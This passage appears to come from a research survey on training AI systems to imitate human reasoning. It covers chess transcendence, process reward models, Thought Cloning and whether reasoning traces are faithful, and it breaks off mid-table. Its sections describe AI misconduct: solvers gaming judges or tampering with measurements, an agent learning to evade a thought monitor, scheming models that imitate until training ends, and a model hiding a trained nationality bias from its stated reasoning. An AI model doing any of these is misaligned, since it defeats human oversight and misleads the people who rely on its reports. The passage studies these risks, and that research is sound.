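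Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of the result at a temperature of 1. If every demonstrator is equally likely to supply each example, the model's expected reward is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them. At a low temperature, it can beat the best demonstrator only if the most common answers are better than that demonstrator's. Their chess results fit this account. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on the weakest players chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1. Its chance of winning rose by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, with much larger gains in a few positions, probably ones where a few players blundered and most did not.

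Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed to improve on its players because stronger players make less varied mistakes, so a vote removes fewer of them. Moves were less varied in the data that included stronger players, though this could be measured only in common positions, mostly openings and endgames. With only three models, other explanations are possible. Some of the models' advantage may also come from avoiding rushed mistakes, since the human players had clocks and the models did not.

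In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this removal of scattered errors "skill denoising". They distinguish it from skill selection, in which a model draws on the source that is good at the task, and skill generalization, in which it does what none of its sources could. The chess experiment supports only denoising. Zhang and colleagues state that it provides no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

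A correct answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. In the rotational-pattern puzzle from the previous section, the 54 correct answers would win unless more than 54 of the 71 common wrong answers were identical.

### Human-like biases in language models

Some human errors are too widely shared to cancel out. One example is belief bias, in which people judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. The argument "All dogs have lungs; all mammals have lungs; therefore all dogs are mammals" is invalid, but it sounds convincing because its conclusion is true. Replacing "mammals" with "cats" keeps the same form but leads to the false conclusion that all dogs are cats. If most people whose writing a model learns from make the same error, sampling at a low temperature will preserve it.

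Language models show a similar pattern. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reports a "content effect", in which models reason less well about abstract or unfamiliar subjects. Its source is a 2024 study by Lampinen and others, so the result describes older models. The survey also cites 2025 studies in which early information had too much influence on a model's answer (anchoring), or in which logically equivalent wordings produced different answers (framing). It does not give the size of these biases, and many of the studies it draws on tested models from 2024 or earlier. These studies show that such biases have occurred, but not how common they are in the newest systems.

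A model's error may resemble a human one without having come from human text. Song and colleagues identify three sources of bias. The first is human error in the training text. The second is the model's design, which can create a bias whatever the training data contain. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, and this favours some positions in the text. The third is later training, in which people who rate the model's answers may reward those that fit their own biases.

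Researchers could separate these causes by changing one at a time. A bias that comes from ratings should be weaker before the model is trained on them. A bias that comes from the model's design should also appear when the model is trained on text that no person wrote. To show that human errors in the text are responsible, researchers would have to add or remove those errors, keep everything else the same, and see whether the bias changes.

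Belief bias is particularly hard to trace. A model trained only on true statements would still treat "all dogs are mammals" as a likely sentence. When the logic is difficult, it might choose the believable conclusion even without training on faulty arguments. People may do the same for a similar reason, in which case the model would share their bias without having copied it.

Other failures differ too much from human failures to be simple imitation. The survey reports that earlier information interferes with recalling later updates far more in language models than in humans. Human text may contribute to this interference, but it can't explain why the models are so much worse.

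### Which mistakes would survive on ARC

These results suggest that a model trained on ARC trajectories and sampled at τ = 1 should make even rare mistakes about as often as they appear in the data. At a low temperature, it should still make a mistake if that mistake is the most common action in the situation, or if the context indicates that it is imitating a weaker solver. An explicit label can indicate this, and the model's own earlier actions might too. After making a beginner's mistake, for example, the model may continue as a beginner would.

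Later training with a checker can remove mistakes that lead to wrong grids, as long as the model sometimes avoids those mistakes, but it is less likely to remove shortcuts that lead to correct grids.

Researchers could test the voting account by planting mistakes. They would take puzzles with scripted correct solutions and replace some of those solutions with trajectories that follow a chosen wrong rule. Since they would know exactly which mistakes they had added, they could tell copied errors from the model's own. With 25 trajectories per puzzle, the account makes these predictions for new grids of the same puzzles:

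| Correct trajectories | Planted mistakes | Correct at τ = 1 | Near τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 with the same wrong rule | 60% | correct |
| 10 | 15 with the same wrong rule | 40% | the planted mistake |
| 10 | 15 with five different wrong rules, three each | 40% | correct |

The middle and bottom rows contain the same number of mistakes. If models trained on the two data sets did equally well near τ = 0, voting would not be the explanation. The predictions assume that the model learns the frequencies accurately and that the routes separate at a single decision.

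A further test should use puzzles with new rules, because votes on one puzzle do not directly determine the answer to another. The researchers could introduce a habit, such as choosing the largest object, and see whether it carries over to new puzzles where the smallest is correct.

The same design would then work with real human mistakes. One model would train on all of a puzzle's ARCTraj trajectories, another only on the successful ones, and a third on scripted correct solutions. If the first model gave people's common wrong answers more often than the third, it would have learned them from the recordings. The third model is needed because some wrong answers are natural readings of the demonstrations that a solver could reach without any human data.

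The researchers could measure compounding error by starting each model from a grid that already contains one wrong action and counting how often it still reaches the answer. They could compare models trained with and without the trajectories in which people undo a mistake. If those trajectories improve recovery, filtering them out to remove human errors would make the solver worse at recovering from its own mistakes.

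## Arguments over human reasoning steps as an alignment target

Some researchers want AI systems to reason in human steps for safety, even if other steps would solve more problems. Most training rewards outcomes, which reinforces whatever produced a high score. The score is usually only a rough measure of what people want, and a capable system may raise it in a way nobody intended, such as by tampering with the measurements. The alternative is to judge the system by its process and require each step to make sense to a person.

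Suppose a company uses an AI system to reduce customer complaints. If the system learns only from the number of complaints, it may learn to hide the complaints form. If it must first write out the steps a competent employee would take, it is less likely to propose this, and a manager can cross out "remove the link to the form" if it does appear.

Judging the process also helps when the outcome comes too late to be useful. Scoring a forecast about pension reform could take twenty years, but an economist can check now whether it uses the right data. This requires someone to break the task into steps short enough for people to demonstrate or assess. ARC needs such supervision less than most tasks do, because a computer can compare the final grid with the answer.

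All of this assumes that the written steps guide what the model does. If the model chooses its actions in some other way, the manager may cross out a sentence without changing the model's behavior.

### The Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021) offered money for a dataset of the thoughts of human dungeon masters, who run text adventures by describing the world and responding to the player. MIRI wanted to test whether training language models to produce "visible thoughts" would make the models easier to understand.

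In the sample that accompanied the offer, a player at a magical academy hears a shout and asks what it was. Before replying, the dungeon master notes that a Fire mage called Morven has just found a zombie, and that the player's roommate recognises the voice, doesn't know about the zombie and will worry about a fire. The player sees only the roommate's answer, in which he names Morven and hopes the academy won't burn down. The thoughts had to help produce the text, not explain it afterwards. In Ericsson and Simon's terms, this is closer to thinking aloud than to explaining, although a paid author who composes each thought does neither.

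MIRI specified runs of about 1,000 steps, each with around 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of story. It estimated that a skilled author would need two months to write a run, and that 100 runs would total 30 million words and take 20 years of work. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and $1 million for the next 100.

The plan was to retrain a language model to work in two modes. One would predict the next thought from the story so far, and the other would predict the next piece of the story from that thought and the story so far. If the thoughts were informative, an untrained observer should be able to use them to predict what happened next. Editing a thought should also change the story accordingly. This second test is more demanding because thoughts that merely accompanied the story without affecting it would fail.

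Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for safety plans that depend on human-like thoughts, but he wanted evidence about whether current systems could work this way. The project did not provide it. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced the closure and explained that MIRI had hoped to obtain the dataset and to find someone who could build an organisation to produce it, but "neither hope played out". Machine learning had also advanced in the meantime. The project's failure shows how hard it is to collect human thoughts on this scale, but not whether those thoughts would have made a model easier to understand.

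### Thought Cloning and its two-part loss

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) trained a model to produce thoughts before acting. Their agent works in BabyAI, a simulated world of nine rooms containing coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. It receives a mission in English, such as "put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key", and sees only the 7-by-7 area in front of it.

The model has two parts. The Thought Generator reads the mission, the observations so far and the earlier thoughts, and writes a new thought such as "open red door to explore". The Action Generator reads the mission, the observations and the new thought, and chooses an action. Training reduces the loss

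L = Σₜ [ − α log p(thₜ | m, o₁ … oₜ, th₁ … thₜ₋₁) − log p(aₜ | m, o₁ … oₜ, thₜ) ]

where m is the mission and oₜ, thₜ and aₜ are the observation, thought and action at step t. The second term is the behaviour-cloning loss with the thought as an extra input. The first applies the same loss to the thought itself, and Hu and Clune gave it double weight (α = 2). If the model gives the recorded thought a probability of 0.5 and the recorded action 0.8, the step contributes 2 × 0.69 + 0.22 = 1.60 to the loss.

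At first the researchers trained the Action Generator only on the demonstrator's correct thoughts, so the agent got no practice recovering from its own bad ones. In one test it pursued the same mistaken plan from step 53 until the run ended at step 2,880. This is the compounding error of ordinary behaviour cloning, but the written thoughts made it easy to diagnose. The researchers fixed it by gradually replacing the demonstrator's thoughts with the agent's own during training.

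The table gives the average success rate on new missions over five training runs.

| Model | Training episodes | Missions completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 million | 91.2 |
| Behaviour cloning, about as many weights as Thought Cloning | 1 million | 91.9 |
| The same, with twice the data | 2 million | 92.7 |
| Thought Cloning's design, without the thought loss | 1 million | 65.5 |
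| Thought Cloning | 1 million, with thoughts | 96.2 |

Thought Cloning cut the failure rate to 3.8%, from 7.3% for the best behaviour-cloning model. The model with the 65.5% result is a less useful comparison because it did far worse than plain behaviour cloning, so its design was probably hard to train without labelled thoughts. Thought Cloning also learned faster than plain behaviour cloning, but its learning rate was ten times as high, which may partly explain this.

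Thought Cloning's advantage grew on missions that were longer or more complex than those common in training. When the researchers supplied correct thoughts during testing, the agent succeeded almost every time, so most of its failures when it generated its own thoughts came from deciding what to do rather than from carrying it out.

### A scripted demonstrator and a safety test

The thoughts Hu and Clune used came from a program rather than from people, although their paper's subtitle includes the phrase "Imitating Human Thinking". The demonstrator was BabyAI's Oracle Solver, which is hand-coded and plans a solution to any mission. Hu and Clune used fixed rules to translate its internal state into short phrases. To make the data more realistic, they added noise, with a 1% chance at each step of a random thought followed by one to six random actions.

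They acknowledge this, and they expect the method to do best on recordings of people talking while they act, such as narrated game videos. But people's reports have gaps that the Oracle Solver's do not. The experiment supports labelling actions with the subgoals they serve, much like the intention labels that improved an ARC solver, but it does not show that the subgoals have to come from people.

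For their safety test, Hu and Clune stopped the agent whenever its thoughts included a forbidden action. They forbade touching red items in one version and picking up balls in another. In the most demanding version, they forbade picking up the object that the agent's mission required. Stopping the agent prevented nearly all forbidden actions, and the researchers could change the rules without retraining it.

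This worked because the agent almost always announced its actions before taking them, even on unfamiliar missions. The demonstrator's thoughts had always matched its plan, and nothing in the training rewarded the agent for acting unannounced. A harder test would be to continue training with a penalty for each run the monitor stopped, then count the forbidden actions that the agent took without announcing them. If announcements became rarer while the actions continued, the penalty would have trained the agent to evade the monitor.

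### Process supervision and its judges

Process supervision judges or rewards each step in a system's own work. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes the usual procedure for mathematics. An annotator compares a model's solution with a reference solution and marks the first significant error, meaning a step that is wrong or that makes the correct answer unreachable unless revised. The steps before the error count as correct, and everything from the error onwards counts as incorrect. The model doesn't have to follow the same route as the reference solution.

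These labels can train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each new step is correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the estimates to score a whole solution:

R = Πₜ p(step t is correct | problem, steps 1 … t)

A solver can use the score to choose among several attempts or as a reward in training. With invented probabilities, it behaves as follows.

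| Solution | Score |
|---|---|
| 10 steps at 0.98 each | 0.82 |
| 9 steps at 0.99 and one at 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 40 steps at 0.98 each | 0.45 |

One doubtful step lowers the score sharply, as it should. But the score also falls with length, so each checking step a solver adds lowers it slightly, even when the step is sound. Training on this score could discourage the checking that seemed to make the reasoning model QwQ's traces useful.

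*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) was an early comparison of feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers. Rewarding final answers was enough to keep errors in those answers low, and it required fewer labels. Feedback on steps, or an approximation of it, helped when the reasoning also had to be correct. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where success can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback elsewhere.

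According to *PRO-Step* (2026), Lightman and colleagues (2023) were the first to show that checking individual steps with a process reward model improves mathematical reasoning. Later researchers replaced the human labels with automatic estimates. For example, a program can have a model complete a partial solution many times and score the latest step by the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step gets 0.75. No person has approved the step, and an unsound step can score well if it tends to precede correct answers, so this method is much closer to rewarding outcomes than the term "process reward model" suggests.

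Later work also found weaknesses in the learned judges. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in the standard datasets GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models that wrote critiques of each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a solver trained directly on a judge's scores can exploit the judge's flaws without improving its reasoning. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that outside mathematics it is often unclear whether a single action was correct.

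People could not judge every reasoning step. R1-Zero, the DeepSeek model trained without example traces, made about 5.3 million attempts during training. Reading them at ten minutes each would take roughly 440 working years. Reviewers could read a sample, but rewarding every step of every attempt requires an automatic judge, which the solver could exploit.

### Approving a step and taking it

Process supervision rewards steps that people approve, whereas behaviour cloning copies steps that people take. Arguments for human-like reasoning often treat these as the same, but they carry different risks. Suppose a solver can take one of four steps next, with these invented figures:

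| Possible next step | How often people take it | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| The usual sound step | 70% | 0.90 |
| A common slip | 30% | 0.10 |
| A sound step that nobody has thought of | 0% | 0.95 |
| An unsound step that fools the judge | 0% | 0.97 |

A perfect imitator makes the slip 30% of the time and never takes either of the last two steps. A solver trained hard to maximize the judge's scores avoids the slip but chooses the step that fools the judge.

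The promise that a system will not do anything unforeseen therefore applies to imitation, while the promise that people can correct its mistakes applies to approval. A trainer could combine the two methods by ranking only the steps that people sometimes take. In this example, the solver would then choose the usual sound step but miss the better one that nobody has thought of.

### When the learner cannot match the person

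Paul Christiano's *Against mimicry* acknowledges the appeal of imitation. If an AI system does only what its user would do, it won't devise an elaborate plan to seize power unless the user would. The user also doesn't have to be good at every task unaided, because the system could imitate a person working with another AI system.

The trouble comes when the learner can't do what the person does. In Christiano's example, a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds on 95% of attempts and knocks them over on the rest. A robot can stack them only slowly, in 10 seconds, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The behaviour-cloning loss for an average attempt is

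L = − 0.95 log p(fast success) − 0.05 log p(failure)

The robot can't succeed quickly, so it can't reduce the first term. (Strictly, that term is infinite, but giving every action a tiny minimum probability makes it a large constant.) The second term is smallest when the robot fails every time. The slow success that everyone would prefer doesn't appear in the loss because the person never did it.

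A written solution can create the same problem when the expert skips a step. A weaker model can copy the words around the gap but may have to guess the missing result, which it might have reached through a longer derivation that the expert never wrote. This may be one reason training directly on expert solutions made the model worse in the DAIL experiments.

Christiano suggests going back to maximisation, for instance by having a rater score how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Slow stacking would then score well. But a system that maximises a rater's score may learn to fool the rater, which imitation was supposed to prevent.

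How much the objection matters depends on how often a learner is less capable than its demonstrators and how it behaves in those cases. Researchers could test this by choosing problems that a model can solve only by a longer method than the expert's, training it on the expert's short solutions, and checking whether it stops using the longer method. If it keeps using that method, the training has done less damage than the robot example implies.

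### Planning further ahead than people do

David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* warns that a capable enough learner imitating people will probably learn something like human planning, but not exactly the same process. A person might plan for a limited period or want only a limited amount of something. An imitator that learned the planning without the limit might pursue a goal much further than the person would, and acquire resources or influence along the way.

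Krueger is unsure how serious this is. He notes that small errors of imitation may be harmless, and that developers might restrict the kinds of model they train to rule out planning.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should be clever enough to tell human planning from optimal planning. Since no person has ever planned on that scale, human data are evidence against the hypothesis that people plan without limit. They also argue that an advanced learning algorithm will probably find any small change to a model that would make it predict people better.

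This reply works only if the recorded tasks run long enough for limited and unlimited planning to lead to different actions. Suppose a learner initially favours unlimited planning by 1,000 to 1 because it is simpler, and some recorded actions are each ten times as probable under limited planning. Three such actions make the odds even, and six favour limited planning by 1,000 to 1. But if every task ends before the two kinds of planning lead to different actions, as might happen with short puzzles such as those in ARC, the odds don't change.

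Even with the right data, a neural network doesn't compare all hypotheses at once. It might learn to plan before it learns how people limit their planning, and so plan too far ahead for a while.

One possible test is to train models to imitate simulated chess players that always look exactly two moves ahead. Researchers would save copies throughout training and give each copy positions where a longer search leads to a different move. A copy that consistently chose the move that the longer search finds would be evidence for Krueger's concern. One that always kept to the two-move limit would support Cohen and Hutter, at least for this kind of planning.

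### Bias and deceit in the people imitated

People reason badly in predictable ways, and they mislead one another. Hu and Clune acknowledge that Thought Cloning could inherit false statements, bias and persuasive rationalisations. They reply that visible thoughts let someone intervene before a flaw leads to action, and that making AI even as safe as a flawed human would be a major advance.

The first part of the reply works only for flaws the reader can recognise. A reader who believes that all dogs are mammals may accept an invalid argument for that claim, just as the writer did. People also censor what they record. A seller hiding damp in a house might think "don't mention the cellar", but in a video made for an audience, the seller is more likely to give a respectable reason for starting upstairs. A model trained on such videos would learn to give the respectable reason.

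Matching human safety may not be enough, because an error rate that people tolerate in one another could be too high for a system that works on a far larger scale. If a person deceives someone in one task out of 10,000, a system with the same rate that completes a million tasks a day deceives someone 100 times a day. The system could also repeat the same deception everywhere, whereas lapses vary more from person to person.

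Selecting or labelling the traces could help, since a model doesn't have to copy everything that people do. It is uncertain how many flaws the reviewers who select the traces would miss. Researchers could plant biased arguments and concealed motives in a set of traces and count how many the reviewers catch. ARC recordings are poor material for this test, because solving a grid puzzle gives people little opportunity to deceive anyone.

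### The cost in capability

Developers who require a solver to follow human reasoning steps may lose to competitors who don't. Computer vision and language processing once relied on systems whose parts had separate, understandable jobs, but networks trained as a whole replaced many of them because they performed better. Developers would face the same pressure to abandon readable steps that made a solver less accurate or slower.

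Several results described earlier suggest that using human reasoning steps as a target would reduce performance, though by differing amounts. The self-taught chess engine Leela plays far better than Maia, which imitates people, but much of that gap comes from Maia copying people's mistakes, which a judge of reasoning steps would try to remove. On ARC-AGI-3's public games, people took more than twice as many actions as Claude Opus 5, but they were playing for the first time, and an experienced player would probably waste fewer moves.

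DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language slightly reduced performance, which is a more direct measure of the effect of requiring readability. But writing in one language is a mild restriction, and a model can satisfy it while reasoning in ways that no person would.

The disadvantage may also disappear where outcomes are hard to measure. A company would have to wait twenty years to train a system on the results of twenty-year forecasts, but it can train one now on steps that economists judge sound. Uesato and colleagues' recommendation is consistent with this. A solver free to use any steps has a clearer advantage on ARC and competition mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

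None of the experiments described here measures how much accuracy, if any, a model loses by reasoning like a human. Researchers could measure this by training copies of the same base model with the same computing budget. One copy would be rewarded only for correct answers, a second would also have to write readable steps, and a third would also lose reward for steps that people rarely take. Researchers would then compare each copy's accuracy with the share of its errors that human reviewers caught. A slightly less accurate solver might still be the better choice if reviewers caught most of its mistakes.

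### The same steps with different aims

Two people can solve a grid puzzle on a website in identical steps for different reasons. One wants the correct solution, while the other wants the payment for each accepted solution. Their recorded actions are the same, so no amount of training on them can determine which aim a model learns. The difference would appear only in a new situation, such as when the website accepts wrong solutions by mistake.

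*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue about AI safety, mentions a comparison of language models to an alien actress. An actress can play a character convincingly without sharing the character's aims, so on this view a model's human-like reasoning steps don't show that it has human-like aims.

Hubinger and colleagues developed a more specific version of this worry in 2019, and Cohen and Hutter adapt it to imitation. In this version, part of a model has its own goal and understands that training will change it if it predicts people badly, so it predicts them well until training ends and then pursues its goal. Cohen and Hutter object that an imitator has little reason to form beliefs about a world that continues after its prediction. They also argue that such a model must contain a separate component that predicts people. The scheming part would only approve that component's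 output, which a constant could do just as well, so training should gradually remove the scheming part.

The second objection depends on the scheming part being useless for prediction. If that part also helped to predict how people plan, training would tend to preserve it. The defence also covers only systems trained to imitate, and developers often follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards departures from human behaviour whenever they raise the score.

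Even a faithful imitator must extrapolate when it faces a choice that no person has faced. Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating people very poorly. A commenter in the forum discussion *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* replies that this leaves no data on what people would do with such power, and that some would probably abuse it. The commenter still considers imitation likely to be safe, but only because it is unlikely to give a system that much power.

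In an exchange published by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a large system built from many human-like steps can understand things that none of its parts understand, and so need not share the parts' good intentions. He compares it to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who doesn't know Chinese answers questions in it by following rules, but can't use the room to order the meal they want. Christiano replies that his case doesn't assume good parts automatically make a good whole, and that misalignment has specific causes. Settling this for a particular system would require finding out whether reviewers who approve each step separately also notice when the steps add up to something harmful.

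Spoken or written reasons might help determine an AI system's aims, because people with different aims can take the same actions. Researchers could test this with two scripted demonstrators that act identically on every training puzzle but pursue different aims. They would train some models on the actions alone and others on the actions and stated aims, then test all the models in situations where the two aims lead to different actions. If the stated aims changed what the models did there, the models would have learned something from the recorded reasoning that they could not have learned from the actions alone.

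## Whether a human-looking trace reflects human-like reasoning

Human-looking reasoning isn't necessarily a guide to what a model does, because a trace can have any of three properties without the others:

- Resemblance: the text reads like the reasoning of a person working on the same problem.
- Faithfulness: the text reflects what the model computes on the way to its answer.
- Shared process: the model's computation works in the way that people's thinking does.

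A chess engine that printed every position it examined would produce a faithful trace, but the trace would run to millions of lines and would not resemble human thinking. A model that learned to write "wait, let me check" could sound like a person while unrelated computations determined its answers. A model might also detect a symmetry much as people do and write nothing about it.

Supervising a model's reasoning steps depends mainly on whether the written trace is faithful to the reasoning that produced the answer. If the model also reasoned the way people do, people could use their experience of one another to predict where it would fail.

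### People and models on ARC-AGI-3

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) recorded people thinking aloud while they played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, whose rules and goals players have to discover. Participants had up to an hour for each game, and a message reminded them to speak after about ten seconds of silence. The dataset contains 144 completed games by 64 people. The study compared these with 119 successful runs by language models on the same games. All the model runs used harnesses that helped the model store what it had seen or build and test a description of the game.

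| | People, 144 games | Models, 119 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Records with a qualitative description of a rule | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Records with an analogy from outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Information-seeking actions that explored without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Information-seeking actions that tested a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Information-seeking actions that followed up a surprise | 9.8% | 4.8% |
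| Information-seeking actions that combined these purposes | 0.1% | 35.5% |
| Wrong beliefs about a rule that the player later corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |
| Failed plans that the player later corrected | 916 of 1,002 | 728 of 822 |

In one game, a participant described an enemy qualitatively, saying that it followed the player's path but not how far behind, and planned to lead it on a detour. A model playing the same game recorded a patrolling enemy's route as five row coordinates and a cycle of eight moves. People and models drew on outside knowledge about equally often. For example, one person took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, and one model compared a game to peg solitaire.

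The difference in exploration is less certain than it looks, because more than a third of the models' information-seeking actions combined several purposes. If all of those included exploring without a hypothesis, the models' total for such exploration would be 46.2%, higher than the people's.

People and models corrected similar shares of their wrong beliefs (73% and 76%). But the models' records contain about five wrong beliefs per run, while the people's contain about one per ten games. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because models write down explicit claims in their reasoning, code and notes, whereas people leave many beliefs unspoken. The figures for failed plans support this explanation, since failed plans are easier to see in a player's actions and both groups averaged about seven per game.

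The study excludes the games that people abandoned, so it can't show how people reason when they never find the rule. Another weakness is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which played 49 of the 119 runs, also assigned most of the labels. The researchers checked small samples of the labels by hand. In one sample, all 30 action-purpose labels were correct. If one label in ten were wrong, a sample of 30 would still contain no errors about 4% of the time.

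### Why model reasoning reads too smoothly

A model can also be prompted to sound like a particular kind of person. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a chemistry student's last remark while working on a problem and had it produce the next remark as a novice would. They compared the results with 630 real remarks by ten students. On a scale where 1 means two remarks have the same meaning, the average similarity was only 0.16. It rose to 0.19 when the prompt also included the problem, the student's earlier inputs and the tutor's feedback.

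Each of GPT-4.1's remarks followed from the one before it much more closely than the students' remarks did, and the extra information doubled this difference. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model reconstructed the whole problem and worked through a solution in several steps. It also overestimated how well the students would do. They got about 36% of the steps right, but GPT-4.1's average prediction was 69%, or 83% with the extra information.

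Borchers and colleagues attribute this to training on polished expert solutions, and think that imitating novices realistically will probably require fine-tuning on real think-aloud data. So human recordings may be well suited to teaching a model to produce human-looking traces, whether or not they make it a better solver. The experiment used short prompts and a model with no special training in long reasoning, so a newer model or a more detailed prompt might do better.

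*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* compared 171,485 traces from 17 open models with 54 human think-aloud records, according to The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think*. The study labelled them for 28 elements of thinking, such as setting goals, checking progress and working backwards. The models used a fairly wide range of these elements on well-structured problems such as mathematics. On moral dilemmas and open-ended cases, they mostly reasoned forwards one step at a time, although a more varied approach was associated with success on those problems. People assessed their own progress and changed their approach more often than the models did.

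On a checkerboard problem, one person gave a short argument based on the colours of the squares. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 7,000 tokens, listing coordinates and repeatedly checking its ideas, before reaching its own abstraction. The study has over 3,000 model traces for every human one, so its description of the models is far more reliable than its description of people.

The elements also predicted correct answers better in people than in models, which could mean that a model's text is a weaker sign of how well it is reasoning. The researchers then instructed the models to follow the patterns in successful traces. Accuracy on the open-ended problems rose by up to 60%, but two weaker models did worse on average and lost up to 70% of their accuracy on some well-structured tasks. The way a model organises its text can therefore affect its answers, though this doesn't show that the text describes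 the computation behind them.

### Whether the answer depends on the text

Researchers can test faithfulness by changing a trace and seeing whether the answer changes. Early results suggested that the words might not matter at all. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a 2024 New York University paper showed that strings of dots could replace readable reasoning. The extra tokens apparently let the model do more computation, regardless of their content.

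Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University found in 2025 that replacing correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not reduce a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote invalid ones while reaching the right solution. The group also objects to treating a trace's style as evidence of human-like reasoning. TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM ‘reasoning’* (2025) likewise argues that expressions such as "hmm" and "aha!" don't show that a model uses the text for the same purpose as a person. Lippmann and Yang's templated traces show how easily a model can acquire such phrases.

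Another 2025 study, from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, tested open reasoning models on mathematics questions. Between 30% and 60% of their reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answer, and removing half of the steps barely lowered performance. But a step with little effect can still be faithful. Someone who adds up a column of figures twice and gets the same total really did the second addition, even though removing it wouldn't change the answer.

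The strongest models are harder to test because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their raw traces. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and said that the company had released the reasoning behind a 2026 proof. OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so outsiders can't use it to find out whether the original trace affected the result. The researchers Quanta interviewed also accepted that findings about small open models may not apply to the newest systems.

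The ARC-AGI-3 records show that a public trace can leave out much of a model's reasoning. With the benchmark's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra completed 12 of the 25 games, and its records contain evidence that it recognised 77.5% of the rules it could have encountered. With a harness that preserves more of its reasoning between steps, it completed all 25, but its records contain such evidence for only 41.2% of the rules. Since it needed nearly all of those rules to finish the games, it must have handled many that its public text doesn't describe.

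### A bias that the reasoning does not mention

Another way to test faithfulness is to give a model a known reason for its decisions and see whether that reason appears in the trace. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary report, describes such a test with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train it to approve loan applications from Canadians and reject those from Americans. They rewarded the decision and the format of the response, but not the content of the reasoning.

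On 2,000 new applications, the decisions followed nationality about 99.5% of the time. The reasoning mentioned nationality in 43.9% of responses, mostly while summarising the application, and never as a reason for the decision. Two of the applications differed only in nationality, and in both, expenses exceeded income by $1,090. The model treated this shortfall as a minor concern for the Canadian and as a serious risk for the American.

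The researchers then took 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality. They switched the nationality in each application, kept the original reasoning, and had the model decide again. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same. So the reasoning usually did determine the decision, but it omitted what had shaped the reasoning. Editing the text could probably have changed the outcome. Someone who only read it would have had no reason to suspect the bias, but could have found it by comparing the model's responses across matched applications.

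This result comes from one small model and a bias simple enough to apply without reasoning. The model's earlier training may also have made it less likely to cite nationality. When the researchers used a financially relevant criterion, whether income exceeded expenses, the model stated it more readily. They expect complex behaviour to require more explicit steps, but don't know at what level of complexity this begins.

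People's verbal reports leave things out too, so a model could think in a human way and still give an incomplete account of it.

### Trace length and human response times

Because a trace may be unfaithful, some researchers ignore its content and measure its length. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda and colleagues (2025) gave the same problems to people and reasoning models, timing the people to the millisecond and counting the tokens in the models' traces. The final version covered seven types of problem, including arithmetic, intuitive reasoning and ARC.

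Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's trace length and human response time averaged 0.57 within a type of problem. Trace length therefore accounted for about a third of the variation in how long people took. Across problem types, the correlation between average trace length and average response time was 0.97, but this rests on only seven points. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that arithmetic took the least effort and ARC the most, for both people and models. Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort predicts human decision time in content moderation*, found a similar relationship in three frontier models.

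De Varda and colleagues don't claim that the traces are faithful. De Varda points out that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and he suspects that the real computation happens in an abstract, wordless form, as he thinks it does in people.

The same problems can be hard for two systems for different reasons. Suppose a person adds numbers column by column, while a program starts from the larger number and counts up by ones. Both will usually take longer with larger numbers, so their times will correlate. But 99 + 1 requires two carries and only one counting step, whereas 50 + 40 requires no carries and 40 counting steps. Comparing times on problems like these can distinguish the two methods, even though a general correlation can't.

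*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and language models share mechanisms in everyday reasoning. It notes that models can give plausible causal explanations without being able to intervene in the world, which researchers once considered essential for learning about causes. If people also rely heavily on familiar patterns, models could resemble them in this respect without reasoning in the careful steps that a written solution suggests.

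### What distillation does to the match

Models that learn by imitation seem to lose some of the match with human response times. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with six smaller models trained on its traces by supervised fine-tuning. They also tested DeepSeek-V3 and the six models before this training. They used the human response times from the earlier study but left out ARC, which they consider a visual task.

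| Model | Average correlation with human times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
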